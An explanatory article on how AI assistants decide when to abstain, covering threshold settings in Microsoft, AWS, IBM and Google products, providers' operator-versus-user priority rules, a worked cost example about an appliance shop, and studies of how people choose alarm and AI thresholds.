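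A stricter document filter can even replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the shop's search finds two passages about fuses. One is from the manual for a similar oven and closely matches the wording of the customer's question. The other is from the right manual but scores lower on similarity because it lists the rating in a table. With a loose filter, the model receives both passages and can pick the one for the customer's oven. With a stricter filter, it gets only the wrong passage and may answer from that. A threshold on finished answers can't cause this error because it only withholds answers. Since a document filter changes what the model reads, an operator can't assume that a stricter setting will lower coverage or raise accuracy.

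When the filter leaves too little text, the model's response depends partly on another setting, which limits responses to the operator's data. If that setting is off, the model supplements the documents with its own knowledge, so strict filtering may lead to more unsupported answers. Microsoft turns the setting on by default but warns in the troubleshooting guide that it "isn't a hard switch" and only encourages the model to stay within the documents.

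How the software splits up documents can affect how often the assistant abstains. The service divides them into passages of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Microsoft suggests trying passages of 256 or 512 tokens if the assistant often says "I don't know" when the answer is in the documents. An operator who lowered a threshold instead might get more answers, but they could be worse, because the search would still miss the right passages.

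Microsoft has deprecated the service and no longer adds new models to it. It will stop working when the GPT-4.1 models are retired, and Microsoft recommends moving to its Foundry Agent Service.

Filters on retrieved text remain common in other products. IBM (2026) describes a filter in its Content Assistant that discards documents below a minimum relevancy score. IBM made the minimum adjustable because some customers want only the most relevant documents and others are less strict. Google's *RelevanceThreshold* describes a similar setting for its workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise. Raising the threshold returns fewer but more relevant search results.

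### A safety filter that also reduces answers

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, another platform for building assistants, has a "content moderation" level that is easy to mistake for an abstention threshold. Microsoft says the lowest level produces the most answers, some of which might contain harmful content, and the highest applies a stricter filter and produces fewer answers. Microsoft said in an earlier guide, *Manage and test your agent-facing copilot*, that a higher level makes answers more relevant, which sounds much more like a quality setting.

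As currently described, the filter isn't meant to catch ordinary factual errors. "Your oven needs a 13-amp fuse" is inoffensive whether or not it is true. Raising the level may reduce errors because the assistant answers less often, but the shop would have no reason to expect the assistant to withhold wrong answers before correct ones.

The two kinds of non-answer also look different to an operator. Microsoft says in its training material that content moderation produces an error labelled "ContentFiltered", while a separate fallback handles questions the assistant can't find an answer to. A shop that counted both as abstentions might mistake the blocking of harmless questions about kitchen knives for caution about facts.

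Another Copilot Studio setting, more directly related to abstention, lets operators decide whether the assistant may use general knowledge from its model's training. Turning this off is meant to restrict answers to the chosen sources, so the assistant should decline questions those sources don't cover. The setting doesn't control how sure the assistant must be that it has read the sources correctly.

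### What the levels mean

The settings also use very different scales.

| Setting | What it acts on | Scale and default |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft question answering: confidence threshold | Match with a stored answer | A score, set for each request |
| AWS Bedrock: grounding and relevance thresholds | The written response | A number of at least 0, which the operator must supply |
| IBM watsonx Orchestrate: retrieval and response thresholds | Retrieved documents, then the response as well | Off, Lowest, Low, High or Highest; default Low, ignored in dynamic mode |
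| Microsoft On Your Data: strictness | Retrieved documents | 1 to 5; default 3 |
| IBM Content Assistant: relevancy threshold | Retrieved documents | 0.0 (off) to 1.0 |
| Google Gemini Enterprise: relevance threshold | Search results | Google sets the default |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio: moderation level | Harmful content | Lowest to Highest; default High |

A threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 isn't necessarily a probability in these products. A relevancy threshold of 0.9 in Content Assistant doesn't mean that 90% of the answers will be correct, or even that 90% of the documents will be relevant. IBM chose the range so that operators' configurations would keep working if the company changed the search engine or the way it measures similarity. But the same number might let through different documents after such a change, so an operator would still have to retest it.

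Named levels avoid implying false precision, but they give the operator even less information. IBM's documentation for watsonx Orchestrate doesn't state how much confidence "Low" requires, or what share of questions an assistant answers at that level. Microsoft explains whether to raise or lower strictness and moderation, but doesn't give the coverage or accuracy of any level. Figures from the companies' own tests would help operators see whether neighboring levels differ at all. However, the shop couldn't rely on those figures to predict its own results, which also depend on its manuals and customers.

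According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, an operator can have Bedrock's check report what it detects without blocking anything. The shop could run the check this way for a month, have staff label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and then see what each possible threshold would have withheld. With enough labels, it could use the procedure described earlier for capping the error rate.

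### Who can reach the controls

Only the people who build or administer the assistant can change these settings, and customers see only the results. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, an organization's administrators can stop anyone from publishing assistants that generate answers, while the people who build an assistant choose its instructions and sources. Builders can also set a moderation level for a single topic. This overrides the level for the whole assistant, so it can be either looser or stricter.

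An operator could pass some of this control to customers. If the shop sets the threshold with each request, its website could offer a "strict" button and send a higher threshold when a customer has pressed it. In Bedrock, the shop could prepare two configurations with different thresholds and switch between them.

In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an organization can adopt a policy that lets people whose work involves sensitive material, such as investigators and lawyers, change a harmful content protection setting. Microsoft designed this setting to give them access to offensive content, not to make answers more or less certain. But the arrangement would also suit an abstention threshold, because the organization decides who may change the setting and the user decides when to change it.

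People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly can ask for more or less caution in their own words. As the prompt experiments showed, such a request can change how often a model answers without making it follow the stated threshold.

### Whose instructions take priority

The companies that train the models also have rules for when an operator and a user ask for different things. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the December 2025 version, which OpenAI reorganized in October 2026, developers' instructions took priority over users' when the two conflicted, and users could change whatever OpenAI and the developer had left open. The default was the bare ranking of correct answers, abstentions and errors mentioned at the start.

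Under those rules, if the shop told its assistant to answer only when it was 90% sure, a customer couldn't override this by asking for a guess. If the shop had said nothing about certainty, the assistant would normally follow the customer's request.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives operators more authority than users. Operators can change Claude's default behavior within Anthropic's limits, and can expand or restrict what users may change. But Anthropic wants Claude to examine requests to loosen its behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. This rule is mainly about potentially harmful requests, but if applied to abstention, it would make it easier for a user to raise the level of certainty an operator requires than to lower it.

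Anthropic also keeps some protections for users that operators can't override. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An operator can therefore make Claude decline more questions, but Claude shouldn't hide this behind a vague answer. Anthropic also asks Claude not to express more confidence than it has, so if an operator lowers the threshold, Claude should guess more often but not present its guesses as established facts.

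Both documents specify whose instruction counts, but neither gives a numerical default threshold. Their rules are useful only if someone has given an instruction and the model can follow it.

### An electrician asks for a guess

Operators have good reasons to want the final say. The shop sees the results of thousands of answers, while a customer sees only a few. It can label past answers and find that its assistant is less reliable about ovens than about dishwashers. It also pays for returns, and customers may hold it responsible for bad advice given under its name.

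The shop usually doesn't know why a customer is asking. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that an oven takes a 13-amp fuse, and the shop has set a threshold of 0.9 because a correct answer saves it 5 dollars and a wrong one costs it 45. A customer writes that she is an electrician, wants to know what to bring, and will check the label on the oven before fitting anything. A correct answer would save her a trip to the van, and a wrong one would do little harm. If a wrong answer is half as bad for her as a correct one is good, her threshold is one third.

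Answering loses the shop 10 dollars on average by its usual figures (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 45). But the shop loses the 45 dollars only if the customer acts on the mistake. If she does check the label, a wrong answer costs the shop nothing, so both sides gain from the guess. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether she will check, which the shop can't verify.

The shop can estimate how often people keep such promises, though. If q is the share of customers who check after saying that they will, the average result of answering is

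0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 45 × (1 − q) dollars.

This is above zero when q is more than about 74%. The shop should let people who claim to be electricians ask for guesses if most of them will check the label, but keep its threshold if many would lie to get an answer. It could also tell the customer where to find the label without guessing the rating, which is less risky but doesn't help her pack the right fuse.

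This calculation covers only the shop's money. If a wrong fuse could cause a fire, the shop may reasonably refuse to guess even when guessing makes money on average, since a few customers who didn't check could suffer serious harm.

### A customer asks for more certainty

The shop's costs can also make its threshold too low for a customer. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of an answer that a customer will act on without checking. A correct answer saves him 5 dollars' worth of time and a wrong one loses him 200 dollars on a repair, so answering loses him 5.25 dollars on average. The shop gains 2.50 dollars on average from the same answer because it doesn't pay for the repair. With the shop's threshold of 0.9, the assistant answers, but a threshold based on the customer's costs would be about 0.98.

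In this case, the customer has a strong claim to a stricter setting, because he bears most of the loss and the shop gives up only 2.50 dollars on average by sending him to a member of staff. If the shop alone controlled the setting, it would save on phone calls at his expense, perhaps without either of them noticing.

A simple way to divide the authority is for the operator to set a minimum threshold and let users choose a higher one. The shop could then refuse customers who want reckless guesses, and customers could raise the threshold if the shop tolerates too many errors. The electrician still couldn't go below the shop's minimum, so the shop would need a separate exception for customers like her.

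A higher threshold also leaves more questions for the operator's staff. Suppose the shop normally uses a threshold of 0.5, which leaves 30 of its original 100 daily questions unanswered, and its staff can handle 50. If customers could choose a threshold of 0.9, which leaves 60 unanswered, the staff could keep up only if no more than two thirds of customers chose it (assuming they asked the same mix of questions as the others). If more did, customers who wanted a more reliable answer might get none that day. The shop could limit the strict setting to electrical questions, where it is most useful.

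The operator can enforce a minimum much more reliably in software than in a prompt, because software can compare two numbers and keep the higher one every time. In a prompt, the shop's "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" might conflict with a customer's "just give me your best guess". The providers' rules give the shop's instruction priority, but a model can follow an instruction to guess more easily than a threshold. None of the prompt experiments tested an operator's threshold against a conflicting user request, so the shop would have to test this itself.

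## Do people choose thresholds well?

Letting the operator set a minimum threshold and the customer choose a stricter one will help only if both pick sensible levels. That requires knowing how bad a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, how often the assistant is right, and how many correct answers it would withhold at each level. The kitchen shop can work all of this out from its records. A customer may know roughly how bad a wrong answer would be, but usually can't know the rest.

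The experiments described here tested people on alarms, email software and forecasting tools, not on language models, but they involved a similar trade-off between two kinds of error. Participants usually moved a threshold in the right direction, but not far enough when the consequences of an error changed. They also liked having control even when it didn't improve their decisions.

### Correct answers that nobody sees

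Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant ten questions, with the same mix of difficulty as the original 100. At a threshold of 0.9, the assistant answers four and declines six. On average it would have got three of those six right, but the customer can't tell which. There is an 81% chance that all four answers are correct, so the customer will probably see no errors and have no sign that the setting might be too strict.

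At a threshold of 0.5, the assistant answers seven questions, and there is a 72% chance that at least one answer is wrong. A customer who discovers a mistake has an obvious reason to raise the threshold, but will later have no equally clear reason to lower it. The customer sees every "I don't know" and may lower the threshold out of annoyance, but the annoyance comes from the number of abstentions, whether or not they prevented errors. Customers also miss some wrong answers, which makes a low threshold look better than it is.

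Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, conclude that users often cannot identify the best setting for an alarm threshold. They find that the right setting is hard to determine, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and that the necessary information is hard to collect. In an AI assistant, the closest thing to a false alarm is a wrong answer, so the same reaction would lead people to choose thresholds that are too strict.

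Research by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin suggests that the context in which people supervise machines can also keep them from learning whether a machine decides better than they do. Workplace Insight describes the research in *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them*.

The shop can avoid this problem by having staff check a sample of the withheld answers. This is easy with an external threshold, because the software already has an answer to every question. If the model itself declines, the shop has to ask again and require a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did in their experiments.

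### What people do when they know the costs

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), Botzer, Meyer and colleagues gave people much of the information that real users lack. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students ran a simulated quality check, deciding whether to produce or reject each product. A warning system showed a red light for products that seemed faulty and a green one for the rest. The students had no other evidence about each product, but they could set how strong the signs of a fault had to be before the light turned red.

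The students knew that either 15% or 85% of the products in a batch were faulty. They also knew the penalties. In some batches, producing a faulty product lost 120 points and rejecting an intact one lost 50, and in others the amounts were reversed. They learned the result of every decision and could change the threshold after every ten products.

The best threshold depends on both the share of faulty products, P, and the penalties:

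β = (1 − P)/P × (penalty for rejecting an intact product)/(penalty for producing a faulty one)

Here β is how many times more likely the system's reading must be for a faulty product than for an intact one to trigger a red light. When 15% of products are faulty and producing one loses 120 points, β should be 2.4. If the penalties are reversed, it should be 13.6.

These settings are easier to compare as probabilities. Rejecting a product is worthwhile when its probability of being faulty is above 50/(50 + 120), or 29%, if producing a faulty one is the costlier error, and above 120/170, or 71%, if rejecting an intact one is. The table converts the students' average settings to this scale. One group saw how often each light would be right at any threshold they considered. Another saw how often faulty products would get a red light and intact ones a green light. (A third group saw neither.)

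| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best cut-off | Chosen by students who saw how often each light was right | Chosen by students who saw how often each kind of product got the right light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Producing a faulty product | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 15% | Rejecting an intact product | 71% | 55% | 36% |
| 85% | Producing a faulty product | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| 85% | Rejecting an intact product | 71% | 50% | 84% |

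The students who saw how often each light was right adjusted well for the share of faulty products, but they kept the cut-off near 50% whatever the penalties were, as if both errors were equally bad. The other group in the table took more account of the penalties but adjusted far too little for the share of faulty products. Across all three groups, reversing the penalties moved the average threshold only about a quarter as far as it should have on the researchers' logarithmic scale.

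The students who saw how often each light was right still did best, losing 8.7 points per product. Those who saw how often each kind of product got the right light lost 9.9, and those with neither kind of information lost 11.8. The detection rates that Botzer and colleagues report imply that students using the best settings would have lost about 5. Their choice of threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, because the students also ignored the light on 5% to 10% of products when they should have followed it.

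A second experiment, with 57 students, separated the two adjustments more cleanly. The researchers started from the same batch and changed either the share of faulty products or the penalties. The best new threshold was the same in both cases. Students who saw how often each light was right moved the threshold slightly too far when the share changed, but only about a third as far as they should have when the penalties changed.

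When asked how they had decided, students often said they aimed for about 95% certainty on one kind of result and about 85% on another. Botzer and colleagues suggest that the students, who had all taken statistics courses, might have had the 5% criterion for statistical significance in mind, though none mentioned it. An assistant's user might similarly type "95%" because it sounds careful, without meaning that one wrong answer is as bad as 19 correct ones are good.

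This is an unfavorable result for abstention thresholds. If an assistant's confidence is well calibrated, each probability already reflects how hard the question is, so the right threshold depends only on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The software therefore adjusts for difficulty, which people did well when they had the right information, and leaves users to adjust for the consequences, which people did badly. The students also knew the exact penalties and got feedback on every decision, which an assistant's users rarely do. Users may care more about a ruined oven than students care about points, but caring more doesn't mean they know which threshold to choose.

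A poorly chosen threshold does not always hurt performance much. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which people who set their own warning thresholds did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, even though they moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Botzer and colleagues still recommend calculating thresholds automatically from the costs and probabilities wherever possible.

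### Why people like controls that may not help them

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a slider in a simulated email program. An AI assistant highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests, and the slider let participants choose between fewer highlights, which might miss some requests, and more highlights, which might include false ones. In the first study, 87% of the participants who saw the slider moved it. Participants who saw the slider also felt more in control than those who didn't, with average ratings of 5.6 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

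In the second study, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which classified half of the emails correctly. One made eight false highlights and missed two requests, while the other made two false highlights and missed eight. Participants rated the version with more false highlights as more acceptable (5.65 against 5.12 out of 7) and judged its accuracy to be about 13 percentage points higher. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false highlights, as many designers assume.

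Kocielnik and colleagues think the reason is that a false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request means reading more carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. Their result doesn't show that people want assistants to guess more. The participants had to deal with every email, so they could notice missed requests, but a customer can't see the correct answers an assistant withholds. Acting on a wrong fuse rating also does more harm than glancing at a useless highlight. With assistants too, people's preferences depend on how much trouble each error causes them, so one default is unlikely to suit every kind of question.

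The slider also made people more tolerant of the version that missed most requests. After using that version, participants who had seen the slider lowered their acceptance rating by 0.17 points, compared with 0.81 for those who received no preparation. These groups had only 18 and 23 people. The researchers had assigned the versions at random, so moving the slider apparently didn't change how the assistant behaved. When they pooled the slider with two other ways of preparing participants, they found no significant effect on speed or accuracy in the task.

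An operator shouldn't treat customers' satisfaction with a control as evidence that it works, because customers might be quite happy with a slider even if the number it sets has no effect on the model.

A control can also help by persuading people to use a system that is better than their own judgment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. Participants earned a bonus for accurately predicting students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

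| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Participants were much more likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts a little, and letting them adjust more made almost no further difference. Those with some control also made more accurate forecasts, but mainly because more of them used the model. Their own changes often made its forecasts worse. In the first round of a third study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts without limit made larger errors than people who had to accept them unchanged.

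In the second round, participants chose their own method. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust freely and 18.2 for those who left the model's forecasts alone. Limited control thus gave people a say without costing them accuracy. (Because the participants chose their methods, the groups may have differed in other ways.)

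This suggests that an operator could offer customers a narrow range of thresholds and still gain much of the goodwill a wider range would bring. The analogy is loose, because these participants corrected individual forecasts rather than setting a general rule. The range also has to include the levels customers need.

Botzer and colleagues describe another forecasting study, by Lawrence and colleagues, in which users were more satisfied when they could alter the display and choose the forecasting model. Their overall performance didn't improve, because some picked inferior models. Those who picked accurate models did better than people who used the same models without choosing them.

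### How Wikipedia's tool builders set thresholds

Operators also have to choose thresholds, and they aren't always experts. Wikipedia offers a well-documented case. Its volunteers built software to find vandalism with the help of ORES, a service that estimated the probability that an edit was damaging. Each tool builder had to decide how high this probability should be before the tool acted. (Wikimedia announced that it would shut down the ORES servers in early 2024 and move to a newer system called Lift Wing.)

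*PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) describes a badly chosen threshold on Spanish Wikipedia. An editor built PatruBot, which automatically undid any edit that ORES scored above a threshold. The threshold was too low, and editors soon complained that they didn't understand why the bot had reverted their work. A bot that acts without human review needs high precision, meaning that nearly all the edits it flags are damaging. A tool that only passes suspicious edits to a person can accept much lower precision to get higher recall, meaning that it catches a larger share of the damaging edits.

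Feedback was lopsided here too. Each editor whose edit was wrongly reverted had a reason to complain and could name the edit. A threshold set too high would have let vandalism through, but readers would have been less likely to trace that to the bot's settings.

ORES later let tool builders state a target, such as precision of at least 90%, instead of choosing a raw threshold. The service then found the threshold that caught the most damaging edits while meeting that target. The ORES team wrote in *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a post on Wikimedia Phabricator, that all of its users wanted to be able to do this. Finnish Wikipedia's settings, also on Phabricator, gave names to such targets for a related model that estimates whether someone made an edit in good faith.

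| Level | Target |
|---|---|
| "maybebad" | Catch at least 90% of bad-faith edits while flagging as few edits as possible |
| "likelybad" | Be right about at least 60% of flagged edits while catching as many bad-faith edits as possible |
| "verylikelybad" | Be right about at least 90% of flagged edits while catching as many bad-faith edits as possible |

A tool builder can learn much more from these names than from "Low" or "High" in the commercial products, because each name has a measurable meaning. A target also remains useful after a model update, because the software can look up the new threshold that meets it. But the tool builder still has to pick the right target, and PatruBot's builder could have caused the same trouble by asking for high recall. As with any cap on the error rate, some flagged edits can also be much more doubtful than the average.

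Kinkeldey and colleagues designed PreCall, a visual interface for ORES, to make the consequences of a threshold easier to see. When a person moves the threshold slider, a chart of precision, recall and the false-alarm rate updates immediately. Rows of symbols below the chart show how many edits the model would classify correctly and incorrectly.

In the designers' worked example, a threshold of 0.5 catches 57% of damaging edits, and 35% of the flagged edits are damaging. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 75% of damaging edits, but only 22% of the flagged edits are damaging, and people have to review 12% of all edits. The designers settle on 0.4 as a compromise, which reduces the review workload to 8% of all edits. The example illustrates what the interface displays, but it doesn't show whether the interface leads people to better choices, because the designers had planned a user study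 but not yet run it.

A newer Wikipedia tool, Automoderator, reverts edits automatically. The plans on Wikimedia Phabricator included a "caution level" that each Wikipedia's administrators would set by choosing from a list or entering a number. In April 2026, according to Phabricator, developers were working on a log-only mode, which would let administrators see which edits the tool would have reverted before they allow it to revert any.

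### When people keep the default

Many users will never choose a threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state one in real prompts, so the default usually applies. The researchers showed participants the email slider on a page of its own, and 87% moved it. Customers would probably use a slider in a settings menu much less.

The shop example shows how much the default can matter when nobody changes it. Suppose some customers ask casual questions, where the error penalty is 1, and others ask serious ones, where it is 9. By the scores calculated at the start, raising the default from 0.5 to 0.9 loses 12 points per 100 casual questions and gains 60 per 100 serious ones.

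If a correct answer is worth the same to both groups, the stricter default is better once more than one question in six is serious. The shop should therefore lean toward caution if it can't tell the groups apart. It shouldn't count on customers to correct a bad default.

### Four ways to ask for a threshold

The design of a control determines how much a person has to work out. The shop could offer its customers any of these.

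| Control | What the customer sees | What the customer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Answer only if at least 90% sure" | How much certainty the question needs |
| Named modes | "Normal" or "strict" | What the shop means by each name |
| Cost question | "How many correct answers would make up for one wrong answer?" | How harmful a mistake would be |
| Examples | "Of 100 past questions, strict mode would have withheld 21 more correct answers and 9 more wrong ones" | Whether that exchange is worthwhile |

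Setting the threshold as a number gives the most precise control, but customers then have to convert costs into a probability. Botzer's students did this badly even though they were told the costs. Many customers would probably choose a round number that sounds responsible.

A customer who answers the cost question with "nine" has stated the error penalty directly, and the software can convert it to a threshold of 0.9. The reply doesn't have to be exact, because with the shop's three groups of questions, any reply from 3 to 18 leads to the same 40 answers. A reply of 2 would be a serious mistake for this customer, because the threshold would fall to 0.67 and the assistant would also answer the 30 questions in the 0.7 group. People may find the question strange, and their replies could change with the wording, so the shop would have to test it on real customers.

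Examples address the feedback problem by showing the correct answers that a stricter mode withholds. In the table, strict mode is worth choosing if one wrong answer does more harm than about 2.3 correct answers do good (21/9). A customer can weigh 21 withheld correct answers against 9 avoided wrong ones without thinking about probabilities. To produce these figures, the shop has to label withheld answers as well as visible ones.

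Moderation API, a vendor of content-filtering software, offers a simpler preview. Its threshold slider shows the distribution of recent confidence scores and counts how many recent items would switch between flagged and unflagged. Users don't have to label any items, but the count doesn't show whether the new decisions would be better. A display that showed only accuracy could also mislead. Botzer's students seemed to aim for about 95% whatever the penalties were, so customers might always pick the shop's strict mode because 95% of its answers are correct, and overlook the answers it withholds.

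Named modes are the easiest to use and can work well. In the MATH experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, two well-separated modes did nearly as well as five. The shop could calculate its own minimum threshold from its costs, as Botzer and colleagues recommend, and offer customers "normal" and "strict" modes with the example figures next to them. To find out whether customers chose well, it would then have to compare their choices with the losses they suffer from mistakes, because their satisfaction with the control wouldn't show this.
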